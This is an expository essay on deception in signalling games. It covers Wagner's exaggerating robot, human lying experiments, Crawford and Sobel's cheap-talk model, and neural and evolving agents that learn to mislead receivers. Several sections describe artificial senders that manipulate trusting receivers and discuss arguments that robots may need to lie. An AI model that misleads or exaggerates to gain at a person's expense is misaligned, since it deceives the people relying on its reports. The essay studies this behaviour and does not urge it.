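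The robot exaggerates by 50 steps in every round. In the first round she subtracts nothing, and the robot gains 50 points and loses 25. If she then moves her correction halfway towards the robot's actual exaggeration after each round, she subtracts 25 steps in the second round and 37.5 in the third. The robot breaks even in the second round and loses 12.5 points in the third. Eventually she subtracts the full 50, and the robot gains nothing and loses 25 points a round. Telling the truth would then be worse for the robot, because she would still subtract 50 and it would lose 50 points.

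Her guesses are almost exactly right except near the top of the scale, where the robot has no deeper shades left to name and she can no longer tell the cards apart. In *Inferring truth from lies*, Oey and Vul propose that people can recover the truth from false messages in this way if bigger lies are worse for the liar and the direction of the deception is known. The judges in their experiment corrected for both.

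The penalty on large lies keeps the claims informative. Without it, the robot would gain from every extra step of exaggeration, so it would name the deepest red for every card. This leads back to the babbling equilibrium.

A receiver who corrects for exaggeration also changes the effect of the proportional penalty. If she subtracts a fixed amount from every claim, each extra step of exaggeration earns the robot 1 point and loses it 0.1·n points. The robot therefore names the deepest red until it has told ten lies. At that point an extra step only breaks even, and any further lie would lose points. So the gradual decline in the original model depended on the penalty and on the receiver's greater doubt about larger claims, and predicting how a robot's lies will change over time requires knowing both.

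### Whether social robots need to be able to lie

Wagner's interest in exaggeration comes from a broader argument about social robots. In the 2014 chapter, he argues that a robot that deals with people in unscripted situations will need to understand why people say false things and "quite possibly" need to be able to say them itself. He gives the example of a robot that rescues an injured person from a disaster. Telling the victim her true chances of survival may be unwise, and people generally consider dishonesty acceptable in such cases.

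His other examples support only the first ability. A robot that helps a teacher may have to tell pupils' honest mistakes from dishonest ones, and a robot that assists with physical therapy may have to judge whether a patient is exhausted or pretending. These robots need a model of lying but don't need to lie themselves, so a designer could build one that recognises exaggeration and never exaggerates.

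The rescue robot also has alternatives to lying. It could decline to estimate the victim's chances, or tell her something true and useful, such as that a medical team is on its way. The philosophers Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who defend some robot deception, give a similar example in which someone asks a friend about a poem, and the friend answers that it must have taken a lot of work. Some people would call this answer misleading, but it avoids giving offence without stating anything clearly false.

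Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, gives the more general case for giving robots some capacity to deceive. Psychologists and evolutionary biologists have long treated deception and concealment as central to social intelligence, since people get along partly by flattering each other and keeping their real opinions to themselves. Several roboticists, including Wagner, conclude that a robot needs some of the same capacity to fit smoothly into human society. Danaher adds that we may wish to reconsider whether robots should fit in so smoothly. A hospital might prefer a robot that is socially awkward but always reports what it has recorded.

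Evidence on what people want from robots gives the argument some support. Danaher cites studies in which people judged robots more by the consequences of their actions, and less by fixed rules, than they judged other people. This could mean they would expect a robot to lie for a good enough reason. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) reports that people in a study accepted a robot's lie about the outside world that spared someone pain, but not a robot's lie about its own capabilities. They usually blamed third parties such as developers for the lies they found unacceptable.

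The first finding fits Wagner's rescue robot. Neither finding fits a robot that exaggerates a colour to win points, because that lie spares nobody any pain. It would seem unacceptable for a robot to exaggerate its abilities, though a manufacturer might well find this profitable.

As the card game showed, a designer who refuses to build in the capacity to deceive must do more than leave out an instruction to lie. The designer can restrict the robot to naming the shade its camera recorded, or deduct points when it names a different one. In the original illustration, telling the truth would be the best choice in every round if the robot lost 1 point for each step away from the recorded shade, starting with the first lie, or a flat 25 points for each lie.

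Both penalties depend on the designer knowing the stakes. If a step turned out to be worth 2 points instead of 1, a robot facing the per-step penalty would exaggerate by 25 steps, and one facing the flat penalty would exaggerate by the full 50. A restriction on what the robot can say would keep working whatever the stakes were.

A robot that cannot exaggerate gives up the 25 points it could earn from its first lie to a receiver who hasn't learned to correct its claims. If the receiver has learned, the robot is better off being unable to exaggerate, provided she knows that it can't. She would then stop subtracting 50 steps, and the robot would score zero instead of losing 25 points a round. Exaggeration is therefore the intelligent choice mainly when the receiver learns slowly or the two meet only briefly.

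Wagner and Arkin's 2009 paper gives a different reason for building robots that can deceive, which is that robots without this ability may lack survival skills in conflicts. The argument is stronger for their example of a military robot hiding from attackers, because it has no relationship with them to protect and doesn't need them to believe it in future. But the argument doesn't carry over to robots that work with patients or pupils. A designer could let the military robot leave a false trail and still restrict a hospital robot to reporting only what its sensors have recorded.

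## How people lie and correct for lies in similar games

Wagner's robots give no weight to telling the truth, and the receivers in the exaggeration models follow a fixed rule for believing, doubting or correcting a claim. In experiments that test these assumptions with people in the same roles, many participants give up money rather than lie for it, and many who hear a claim from someone with a known motive to exaggerate adjust it in the right direction.

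### How large a lie people tell

The simplest experiments have no second player who can lose by believing a lie. A participant privately sees a random number, reports a number, and earns an amount that depends only on the report. Someone who cares only about money should always report the highest number. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports that in most earlier experiments, between 40% and almost 70% of participants were fully honest. The rest were either full liars, who claimed the maximum, or partial liars, who exaggerated but claimed less than the maximum.

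Partial lies are harder to explain than honesty or full lies, because a person who minds lying could tell the truth and one who doesn't could claim the maximum. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, compared versions of the task in which the experimenter could and could not verify the number a participant had seen. The maximum was the most common lie, but some participants told smaller lies, and more did so when the experimenter could not verify the number.

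The reputation explanation for why people tell smaller lies when nobody can catch them is that they want to look honest to someone who sees only the report. Suppose 100 people each draw a number from 1 to 10, and 10 of them draw a 10. If 40 others falsely claim a 10, only 10 of the 50 claims are true, so anyone who reports a 10 looks like a probable liar. If eight people honestly report an 8 and two others claim it falsely, 80% of those claims are true. A liar who says 8 therefore gives up a little money but looks much more honest. When the experimenter has a record of the draw, a false 8 is as obvious as a false 10, so the smaller lie doesn't make the liar look more honest.

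Reputation should also matter more when the top number is rare. If only one person in 100 drew a 10 and 40 others claimed it, one claim in 41 would be true. Gneezy and colleagues found more partial lying when they made the highest outcome less likely.

A rival explanation is that larger lies feel worse. *The moral cost of lying* (2020) describes a near-consensus that at least some people bear a moral cost that rises with the size of the lie. Such a cost can make a partial lie the best choice, as the penalty on large exaggerations does in the robot model. But it produces the same partial lies whether or not the experimenter can see the draw, so it cannot explain the difference between the two versions by itself, although it may operate alongside reputation.

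Sun and Papadokonstantaki (2023) recruited 231 students at Washington University in St. Louis for *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication*. The students drew numbers from 1 to 10 and earned 50 cents for each unit they reported. For 97 of them, the software recorded the draw but linked it only to a screen name. When these 97 students had to report a single number, 42 lied, and 41 of those 42 claimed a 10.

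Other students took part on camera and under their own names, but the experimenter could not see their draws. They reported 7.0 on average, compared with 8.2 among anonymous students whose draws were also hidden. Honest reports would average about 5.5. The named students also reported 8 and 9 more often relative to 10, as one would expect of people who want to look honest.

Kartik and Hurkens suggest a simpler division in *Would I Lie To You?*, based on data from an earlier experiment by Gneezy, in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the result, however small the gain. The 97 anonymous students come close to this pattern. Those with low draws lied somewhat more often, but this is weak evidence against it, because a student who draws a 10 has nothing to gain from lying. The smaller lies of the named students fit less well, since someone willing to lie who cares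 only about the money should claim a 10.

The anonymous liars behaved much as if lying carried a flat penalty, which affected whether they lied but hardly ever how far their claims were from the truth. For people who care how they look, the penalty depends on how suspicious the claim is, which neither a flat penalty nor one based on distance from the truth captures. These experiments can't test Wagner's assumption that the penalty rises with the number of earlier lies, because each person reported only once or twice.

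### How a judge can recover the truth from an exaggeration

Oey and Vul put a receiver, the judge, back into the game. In each of 100 rounds, a sender drew 100 red and blue marbles and could click on them to change their colours before showing them to the judge. The judge then guessed how many red marbles the sender had really drawn. Participants alternated between the two roles.

The judge lost a point for each marble the guess was off. The sender gained a point for each marble of error in a direction the experimenters had fixed in advance. About half of the participants played a version that rewarded senders for guesses that were too high, and the rest played one that rewarded them for guesses that were too low.

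Large lies were laborious because they took more clicks. Under the linear rule, each change of colour took one click. Under the quadratic rule, the first change took one click, the second two, the third three, and so on, so changing ten marbles took 55 clicks instead of 10.

A judge who knows the sender's goal and the clicking rule can estimate the true number from the report. If the sender wants a high guess, the true number is probably lower than the reported one. How much lower depends on how many marbles the sender would bother to change. Suppose the quadratic rule applies and the sender thinks a point is worth five clicks. The sender will then change five marbles, because the fifth change is just worth making but a sixth is not. The sender will make the same number of changes however many red marbles were drawn, as long as there are at least five blue ones to change, so the judge can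 subtract five from every report.

| True number of red marbles | Report with 5 added | Judge's estimate after subtracting 5 | Report with a varying amount added | Judge's estimate after subtracting 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45 | 40 | 43 | 38 |
| 48 | 53 | 48 | 53 | 48 |
| 61 | 66 | 61 | 68 | 63 |

When the sender always adds five, every report is false, but the judge recovers every number exactly. When the sender adds three, five and seven, the judge's estimates are still right on average and never miss by more than two. In both cases, a judge who believed the reports would be five too high on average.

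Subtraction fails near the end of the scale, as it does for the deepest reds in the exaggeration model. *Truth and Deception* (2026) also notes this limit. The problem rarely arose in the experiment because 95% of draws fell between 14 and 86.

The linear rule gives the judge less information. In theory, a sender who values a point more than the effort of one click should keep clicking until no blue marbles are left. The participants stopped much sooner, after about 7.4 marbles on average, compared with 2.5 under the quadratic rule. Perhaps the clicking became tedious, or they thought a very large lie would look implausible.

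Oey and Vul analysed data from 131 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego. As senders, those who wanted a high guess overstated the number of red marbles by 6.1 on average, and those who wanted a low guess understated it by 4.9. As judges, they subtracted 7.0 from reports they expected to be too high and added 5.8 to reports they expected to be too low. Their corrections were 4.2 marbles larger under the linear rule, where lying took less effort.

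Oey and Vul did not tell the participants that their opponent was a program. The program shifted its reports by five marbles on average under both rules, so judges facing inflated reports overcorrected slightly and ended up about two marbles too low. Since the program lied by the same amount under both rules, the judges couldn't have learned from its behaviour to correct more under the linear one. They also saw only the running scores, once every five rounds. Their corrections must have come mostly from what they expected a sender to do, and this expectation was wrong for at least one of the two rules.

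Many judges seem to have estimated the sender's lie by asking what they would have done in the sender's place. Within each version of the game, participants who told larger lies as senders also made larger corrections as judges. Their own lies accounted for 32% of the variation in their corrections, though this is only a correlation.

The instructions told the participants what the sender wanted, which people often don't know outside a laboratory. But *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites experiments in which receivers knew the sender's incentives and still trusted messages too much, and others in which general distrust or risk aversion led receivers to give messages too little weight.

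### When people mislead with a true statement

Subtraction can correct a number that a sender has shifted in a known direction, but not a true description that leaves something out. In *Strategies of Deception*, Franke, Dulcinati and Pouscoulous (2019) studied such descriptions in a card game with 103 online participants.

The participant saw two cards, one with a green border and one with a red border, and had to complete the sentence "The green card is the card where…" for a guesser. The guesser saw the same cards without the border colours and had to find the green one. The participant was promised a bonus that grew with the number of times the guesser picked the green card in the cooperative game, or the red card in the competitive game.

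Each round offered three ways to complete the sentence. One pointed to the green card, one to the red card, and one fitted both cards or neither, so it didn't help the guesser. In some rounds, pointing to the red card required a lie, such as saying that all the objects were rockets when the green card showed only umbrellas.

In other rounds, the completion that pointed to the red card was literally true of both cards. For example, if every object on the green card is a key but only some on the red card are, "Some of the objects are keys" is true of both. A listener who takes "some" to mean "not all" will still choose the red card. Linguists call this kind of unstated inference an implicature.

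The guesser was again a program, but this time the participants believed it was a person. In the competitive game, it always chose the card described for one group and the other card for another group. If a description fitted both cards or neither, it chose at random. The participants could learn how it chose from 18 practice rounds.

As in the robot's card game, the sender does best to mislead a trusting guesser and tell a suspicious one the truth. This game adds a third choice, the uninformative description, which wins half the time against either kind of guesser. A sender who cannot tell which kind they face may prefer it.

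Participants who had learned the guesser's habit mostly exploited it. They described the red card to the trusting guesser, using a lie in some rounds and a misleading truth in others. They described the green card to the suspicious guesser, who then chose the red one. But only 19 of the 33 participants with the trusting guesser and 19 of the 31 with the suspicious one met the standard for having learned the habit, and the others showed no clear preference among the three completions.

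Participants were generally less consistent at misleading with "some" than at lying, choosing the winning completion less often in those rounds than in rounds with "all" or "none". The exception was a group who had indicated in a separate test that they expected their partner to read "some" as "not all". Against the trusting guesser, this group used misleading truths as consistently as lies. All participants treated number words like plain statements, perhaps because most people understand "five" to mean exactly five.

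Successful learners won more often against the suspicious guesser than against the trusting one, even though the reasoning is more complicated. Franke and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of repeatedly ignoring the card that the sentence is supposed to describe. A dislike of lying does not seem to be the cause. It could explain why learners did better against the suspicious guesser, where the winning description was true, but it should also have made misleading truths easier than lies against the trusting guesser, and they were no easier.

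No round offered both a misleading lie and a misleading truth, so the experiment doesn't show which people prefer. Franke and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Montague and colleagues in which the receiver could check the hints and trust the sender less after catching a false one. Senders in that experiment preferred misleading true hints. In a similar game by Ransom and colleagues, which did not allow false hints, senders misled receivers they expected to be trusting and gave uninformative hints to those they expected to be suspicious. Together these results suggest that people lie or mislead when they expect to be believed, prefer to mislead with true statements when someone can check what they say, and say nothing useful when they expect suspicion but can't predict how to exploit it.

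Sun and Papadokonstantaki found a similar preference for misleading truths when money was at stake. In a second task, their participants could report several numbers, and the computer picked one at random to determine the payment. The researchers counted a report as true if it included the number the participant had drawn. A student who drew a 4 could therefore report "4 or 10" truthfully and earn as much on average as someone who reported a 7.

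Among the 97 anonymous students whose draws the software recorded, the number of liars fell from 42 to 30 when students could make such vague reports. Sixteen students who had lied in the other task now told the truth. But the average report rose from 7.6 to 8.1, and the number of students who reported only the exact number they had drawn fell from 55 to 23. The reports therefore revealed less about the draws, even though fewer students lied.

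Reputation also affected the use of vague reports. 75% of students who took part under their own names gave them, compared with about half of the anonymous students. The named students also more often listed consecutive numbers, which looks less calculating than "4 or 10".

Asking for an exact answer prevents people from being vague to avoid lying. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) argues that when people dislike lying, someone who needs information from them can benefit from asking for it directly, because any misreport is then an explicit lie. But in the students' results, exact questions produced more outright lies as well as more precise truths.

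### What a machine sender should expect from people

Human senders tend to reveal more than equilibrium theory predicts, according to the experiments cited in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, so paying attention to them is often sensible. Listeners who are used to other people could therefore be too trusting of a machine that gains from their mistakes and has no aversion to lying.

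People who assume that a program lies as much as they do may correct too little for its lies. Suppose a person would add five marbles to her own reports and therefore subtracts five from everyone else's. If a program adds 20, her estimates will be 15 too high. She could fix this once she saw the true numbers, but if she saw only a running score, it might take her a long time. The participants in these games did not know they were playing against programs. If they had known, they might have expected larger lies, or none.

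As the exaggeration model showed, people may also discount an honest machine's true reports. If they subtract five from every report and the true number is 48, the machine has to falsely report 53 for them to guess correctly. In a game with only two colours, it can't offset their distrust with a slightly larger claim.

Some people prefer vague truths to lies because they dislike lying, and a penalty for false statements could lead a machine to do the same. Suppose a robot benefits when a person guesses too deep a shade, and its camera has recorded a pale pink. "Somewhere between pale pink and crimson" would be true but could still push her guess towards a deeper shade. Requiring the robot to name the exact shade it recorded would prevent this, which merely forbidding false statements would not do.

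## Neural networks that learn to signal when interests partly conflict

Game theory predicts that even a sender with no objection to lying will make vague statements, such as "somewhere between pale pink and crimson", if its interests partly agree with the receiver's. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel proved this in 1982 in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Researchers have since given learning programs the same kind of problem, without telling them what any message means or that a message could be false.

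### Crawford and Sobel's model

The hidden fact is a number x, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sees x and sends a cheap-talk message, and the receiver then chooses a number y. The receiver loses (y − x)², so it does best when y equals x. The sender loses (y − x − b)², so it does best when y is higher than x by b. The amount b, called the bias, is the degree of conflict in this game.

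Suppose b is 0.1 and the sender adds 0.1 to every number it reports. A receiver who expects this subtracts 0.1 and recovers x, so the sender does better by adding 0.2. The receiver then subtracts 0.2, and so on. In the marble game, the effort of making extra clicks for larger lies limited this escalation. This game has no such limit, so no fixed exaggeration can last against a receiver who expects it.

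A code that reports only intervals can last. Suppose the sender says only "low" or "high", with the cut at 0.3. After "low", x could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3, so the receiver chooses the midpoint, 0.15. After "high", it chooses 0.65. A sender that sees 0.25 would like the receiver to choose 0.35. The truthful message leads to a choice 0.20 too low and the false one to a choice 0.30 too high, so the sender tells the truth. It would still like to exaggerate slightly, but saying "high" would exaggerate too much.

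The cut has to fall where the sender is indifferent. At x = 0.3 it wants 0.4, which is exactly halfway between 0.15 and 0.65. The same condition at every cut makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest interval has length L and there are N of them, their lengths add up to

N·L + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

L must be positive, so N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. With b = 0.1, this quantity is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so at most two intervals are possible. With two, L is (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3.

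| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Cuts between intervals | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

A single interval is the babbling equilibrium.

The sender's incentive to exaggerate hurts the sender itself. With b = 0.1 and two intervals, it loses 0.041 a round on average, compared with 0.01 if the receiver always learned x exactly. The sender would therefore gain by committing to tell the truth, but cheap talk gives it no way to do so. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which matches ideas from game theory to their counterparts in machine learning, treats the version in which the sender commits in advance as a separate case, called Bayesian persuasion.

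### Targets on a circle

Crawford and Sobel's players already understand the game, whereas a neural network starts with random messages and changes them by trial and error. For some years there was little evidence that two such networks would develop a useful code unless they shared a goal. In a negotiation game that Cao and colleagues tested in 2018, independent, self-interested agents did not learn to communicate. The review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) found that most work still used cooperative agents, and noted that theory does not guarantee meaningful communication when incentives differ.

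Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) set out to disprove the belief that competing agents do not learn to communicate. For *Emergent Communication under Competition*, they built a guessing game in which they could vary the conflict from none to total. The sender's target is a random point on a circle, and the receiver's target lies a fixed angle b further round. The sender sees its own target and sends one symbol from a fixed list. The receiver sees only the symbol and picks a point. Each player's loss is the angle between that point and its own target.

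When the angle b between the players' targets is 0, they want the same thing. When b is 180 degrees, their two losses always add up to 180 degrees whatever the receiver does, so their interests are fully opposed. Because a circle has no ends, no target is easier to guess than another. If the messages carry no information, each player misses by 90 degrees on average.

| Offset b | Receiver's loss if it learns its target exactly | Sender's loss in that case | Loss of each without communication |
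|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0° | 90° |
| 45° | 0° | 45° | 90° |
| 90° | 0° | 90° | 90° |
| 135° | 0° | 135° | 90° |
| 180° | 0° | 180° | 90° |

The sender is better off with a fully informed receiver than with one that guesses blindly if their targets are less than 90 degrees apart, and worse off if they are more than 90 degrees apart. Some room for agreement remains above 90 degrees. For example, when the targets are 120 degrees apart, a point halfway between them is only 60 degrees from each. But a receiver that knew its own target would choose that target instead of the halfway point.

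Each network learned only from its own loss. The receiver's loss changes smoothly with the point it picks, so the researchers trained it by gradient descent, adjusting its weights in the direction that reduces the loss. The sender's choice can't change smoothly from one symbol to another, so they trained it with REINFORCE, a standard trial-and-error method that makes a symbol more likely after a good result and less likely after a bad one.

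The players communicated in proportion to how far their interests agreed. Communication was strongest when they shared a target and appeared mainly in games that were more cooperative than competitive, meaning those with an offset below 90 degrees. In the fully opposed game, the players had nothing to gain jointly, as with the cards. The networks learned to communicate without any special training method, so the earlier failures had not shown that competing networks cannot communicate.

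Noukhovitch and colleagues then returned to the negotiation game and concluded that communication emerges there only if both agents benefit from it. After they changed the game slightly, the competing agents did communicate. *The Signaler-Responder Game* (2024) independently supports this conclusion with a much simpler set-up that has eight possible pairs of strategies. One agent sometimes has a need and can signal it, and the other can respond. The agents learn by Thompson sampling, a method that tries each option in proportion to its estimated chance of being the best. They learned to communicate only if the signaller gained on balance from signalling and the responder from responding.

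So the old belief was wrong about partial conflict, though not about full conflict. But the evidence on full conflict is thin. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) found only one work in which agents competed for rewards with no common goal.

### Why a useful code need not be a stable one

If the receiver answers each symbol with one definite point on the circle, babbling is the only equilibrium for any offset above zero, even 1 degree, which affects how to read these results. On Crawford and Sobel's line, each interval must be longer than the last by 4b. A short calculation, which is not from the 2021 paper, gives the same rule for arcs on the circle. But the arcs form a loop, so every arc would have to be longer than itself, which is impossible.

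Yet players can communicate well without being in equilibrium. With an offset of 10 degrees and four symbols, each covering a quarter of the circle, the receiver responds to each symbol with the middle of the matching quarter, shifted by 10 degrees to suit its own target. The response is then 22.5 degrees from the receiver's target on average and 23.6 degrees from the sender's. The sender can improve slightly by shifting the borders between its quarters by 10 degrees. The receiver then shifts its points by another 10, and the sender moves the borders again. After 36 such rounds the code has turned through the full circle, and neither player has ever missed by close to 90 degrees.

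The meaning of each symbol keeps changing in this example because the sender keeps trying to gain 10 degrees and the receiver keeps undoing the gain. The code would look like sensible cooperation at any single moment.

### Telling communication from manipulation

The usual evidence that agents have learned to communicate is that they score better with a message channel than without one. According to *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), this test is useful but coarse. In the paper's experiments, two agents with partly shared interests played games defined by small payoff tables and could exchange symbols before acting. An agent may send symbols that match its next action while the other agent ignores them, so an experimenter who looks only at the symbols would find a code that the other agent doesn't use.

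One remedy is to measure influence, for example by silencing the sender and recording how much the receiver's behaviour changes. When interests conflict, however, influence can be high even if the messages harm the receiver. Suppose the offset between the two agents' targets is 180 degrees and the receiver has come to believe that each symbol names the sender's target, so it always picks the opposite point. If the sender switches to naming the point opposite its own target, the receiver will pick the sender's target, giving the sender a loss of 0 and the receiver a loss of 180. Measured influence would be at its maximum because the symbols completely determine the receiver's choice, although the receiver would do far better to ignore them.

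Noukhovitch and colleagues call it manipulation when the sender gains at the receiver's expense, and use "communication" only when both benefit. An experimenter can tell the two apart by comparing each player's loss with 90 degrees, the expected loss without informative messages. If both losses are below 90, the players are communicating. If the sender's loss is below 90 and the receiver's is above it, the sender is manipulating the receiver.

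This test catches the harmful cases, but it compares the messages with silence, not with the truth. With an offset of 60 degrees, a sender could use the same trick to bring a trusting receiver to the sender's own target. The sender would lose nothing, and the receiver would end up 60 degrees from where an honest message would have taken it. Since 60 is less than 90, both would still do better than with no messages, so the test would count this as communication even though the sender misleads the receiver every time.

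The measure must also count only information that the receiver can use. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, whose experiment is described below, give the example of a sender in Crawford and Sobel's game that uses one message for the two extremes, 0 and 1, and another for everything in between. The messages reveal a good deal about x, but the average of x is 0.5 after either one, so the receiver chooses 0.5, as it would have done with no message. A statistical measure of information would detect a code here, while a measure based on payoffs would correctly give zero.

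### When agents anticipate each other's learning

An ordinary learning agent treats the other player as fixed. In the turning code above, the sender shifts its borders as though the receiver would stay where it is, but the receiver moves every time. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), a method in which an agent takes the other's next adjustment into account. If the sender's weights are s and the receiver's are r, an ordinary sender changes s to reduce its loss at (s, r), while a LOLA sender changes s to reduce its loss at (s, r + Δr), where Δr is the step that the receiver is about to take in response. To calculate Δr, the sender needs to know or estimate the receiver's loss and weights.

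Noukhovitch and colleagues found that LOLA made learned communication more stable and more successful, especially in the more competitive games. A simple calculation suggests that looking one step ahead can make a sender exaggerate more rather than give up exaggerating. Suppose the offset is 30 degrees and the receiver corrects half of any shift in its next step. An ordinary sender shifts its messages by 30 degrees, but a sender that accounts for the correction shifts them by 60, so that 30 remain afterwards.

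The improvement probably has another source, then. Ordinary learners respond to the other player's previous strategy, and when interests conflict, both can keep adjusting to outdated behavior until their signals become confused. Agents that anticipate how the other player's strategy will change may keep a working code for longer, even if neither has become more honest.

### A learning sender on Crawford and Sobel's line

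The closest later experiments have gone back from the circle to the original line, where theory makes exact predictions. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, let two simple learning programs with no memory of earlier rounds play Crawford and Sobel's game. The programs settled into equilibrium play, and the sender's messages became less informative as the bias rose. At intermediate biases they were about as informative as in the best equilibrium for both players or the second best. (At a bias of 0.05, these would be the equilibria with three intervals and with two.)

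Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, got a different result by changing the receiver. Theirs always knows the sender's current habits and responds to them as well as possible, like a population of users who work out a recommendation system faster than it changes. The sender is a lookup table, simpler than a neural network. It holds a running score for each pair of state and message, and after each round it updates the pair it has just used:

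new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × payoff,

where α is 0.05. Messages with higher scores become more likely, and a small share of messages stays random so that the sender keeps experimenting. In the simulations, x could take 21 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1.

The first tests used a bias of zero. Even a sender that started by babbling learned to communicate in all 1,000 runs, and it gained at least 98% of what it would have gained with full honesty. Small accidents make babbling unstable. If the sender happens to use one message slightly more often for high numbers, the receiver responds to it with a slightly higher choice. This benefits the sender when the number is high, so it uses the message even more often for high numbers.

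No run reached complete honesty, however, because senders exaggerated for a reason unrelated to conflicting interests. Suppose 10% of messages are random. A receiver that receives "0.15" must allow for this, so it chooses 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.185. If x is 0.15, the sender does better to send the false message "0.10", because the receiver then chooses 0.14, which is closer to x. But once the sender does this regularly, the receiver discounts extreme messages even more, and the sender ends up using the same message for several numbers near each end of the scale.

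With a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, the sender never settled on a fixed code. Calvano and colleagues prove that this kind of learning cannot end at any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria once the bias exceeds a small threshold (0.025 for 21 values). In the simulations, the sender used a single message for all the highest numbers. Below them, it kept using the messages for slightly higher numbers, and the receiver kept lowering its interpretation of those messages. The sender gradually stopped using the message for the lowest number, except in random experiments. The receiver therefore came to treat that message as uninformative and answered it with a choice near the middle of the scale. The sender then began to use it for middling numbers.

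Despite this constant inflation, the receiver learned more from the messages than it would have in the best equilibrium, and both players earned more. The sender's attempts to exaggerate fail almost as soon as it makes them, and it benefits from this because it does better with a fully informed receiver than with one that knows only which interval the true value falls in.

The sender profits without having foreseen any of this. It judges each message only by the payoff that follows and ignores how a change in one state affects the receiver's response in others. The sender also cannot demonstrate a commitment to honesty and be rewarded for it, because the receiver can't tell a deliberate change from a random experiment. This inability distinguishes the result from Bayesian persuasion.

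How much of this applies to people depends on how quickly they adjust. Calvano and colleagues expect a receiver slower than the sender to get less information. The sender would be correcting for habits the receiver had already changed, its messages could become more and more extreme, and communication might collapse into babbling. They had not tested this, and their receiver adjusts considerably faster than the judges in the marble game, who saw only a running score. It is also unclear why Condorelli and Furlan's programs settled down when this sender did not. The reason may be that Condorelli and Furlan's receiver was itself a learner, but the two experiments also differ in other ways.

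### What reward alone produces

Wagner gave his robot its payoffs, its statements and a procedure for choosing between them. In the circle game, the researchers set the targets and the losses, and the networks learned how to use the symbols. The symbols had no meaning at the start, and nobody labelled any of them as a lie. When a sender in such a game pulls the receiver towards its own target, it does so because messages with that effect led to smaller losses during training.

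This is better evidence than the card game that rewards can produce misleading messages without a designer planning them, although whoever sets the rewards still decides how far the two sides' interests conflict. It doesn't show that conflict always produces misleading messages. Across much of the range between full agreement and full opposition, the same rewards led the networks to send each other useful information, and the researchers could predict from the offset how useful it would be.

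It is also hard to say whether these senders lie, because a symbol whose meaning turns steadily round a circle doesn't state anything definite enough to be false. The problem disappears if the messages have ordinary meanings that some receivers take at face value. Calvano and colleagues tried versions of their game with a few such naive receivers, or with a small penalty for sending a message other than the one that names the true number. The sender then adopted the ordinary meanings and behaved much as before. In those versions, a sender that sees 0.30 and sends the message for 0.35 makes a false statement about the number it saw.

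## Populations of senders that evolve to mislead

Each network in the circle game adjusted its own behaviour during training. Misleading messages can also spread through a population in which no agent learns to mislead, if more successful habits become more common. Researchers have observed this in simulated senders that report a coin toss, and in robots that compete for food and can light up or stay dark near it.

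### Copying the winners

Vieira and Fontanari simulate equal numbers of senders and receivers playing the coin-toss version of the fully opposed game. Players never change roles. As before, the sender wins v points if the receiver guesses wrong and loses w if the receiver guesses right. The receiver wins g points for a right guess and loses h for a wrong one.

| | Receiver believes (sender / receiver) | Receiver disbelieves (sender / receiver) |
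|---|---|---|
| Sender lies | +v / −h | −w / +g |
| Sender tells the truth | −w / +g | +v / −h |

At any moment, every sender is either a liar or a truth-teller, and every receiver is either a believer or a disbeliever. If a share b of the receivers are believers, lying earns (v + w)(2b − 1) more than telling the truth, the same advantage as against a single receiver who believes a share b of the messages. This advantage is zero only when b is one half, because liars and truth-tellers win and lose the same amounts but succeed against opposite groups of receivers. With v = 30 and w = 10, for example, liars and truth-tellers both average 10 points when half of the receivers believe. When 60% believe, liars average 14 and truth-tellers 6.

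The same reasoning applies to receivers. If a share q of senders lie, believing has an advantage of (g + h)(1 − 2q) over disbelieving, which is zero when half of senders lie.

At each step, the program picks a sender and a receiver at random to play a round, then picks a second pair to do the same. If the first sender lost and the second won, the first may copy the second's habit, and the same goes for the receivers. Winners never copy anyone, and players see only the results of others in their own role.

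A player's stake is the gap between winning and losing, which is v + w for a sender and g + h for a receiver. A loser copies a winner in the same role with a probability equal to its own stake divided by the larger of the two stakes. If senders have 20 points at stake and receivers have 40, a losing receiver always copies a winning receiver, while a losing sender copies a winning sender half the time. Receivers therefore change their habits faster than senders in this case.

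### Cycles that end by accident

In a very large population, the shares of liars and believers change at rates proportional to

liars: (v + w) · q(1 − q)(2b − 1)

believers: −(g + h) · b(1 − b)(2q − 1).

Lying spreads while more than half of the receivers believe what they are told, and belief declines while more than half of the senders lie. If 60% of senders lie and 60% of receivers believe them, lying spreads and belief declines until fewer than half of the receivers believe. Lying then works less well than telling the truth, so it declines too. Once liars are a minority, belief recovers, and the cycle starts again.

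The half-and-half mix, which is the equilibrium of the fully opposed game, lies at the centre of this cycle, but the population does not converge to it. With equal stakes and this starting point, Vieira and Fontanari's formulas imply that both shares stay between 36% and 64% indefinitely. A calculation from the same equations shows that receivers are right in exactly half of the rounds over a full cycle. Senders gain from lying during part of the cycle and lose the same amount during the rest.

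Real populations are finite, so luck also matters. In simulations with 1,000 players in each role, the shares followed the predicted cycle for about one round and then drifted away from it. Eventually one habit disappeared from one of the roles and never came back, because there was nobody left to copy it from.

Once a strategy dies out in one role, the other role has an easy task. In one simulated run, the liars died out first. Believing a report then always won the round, so believers took over. In another run, the believers died out first. Truth-tellers then replaced the liars, and senders won every round without lying because the remaining receivers disbelieved every report.

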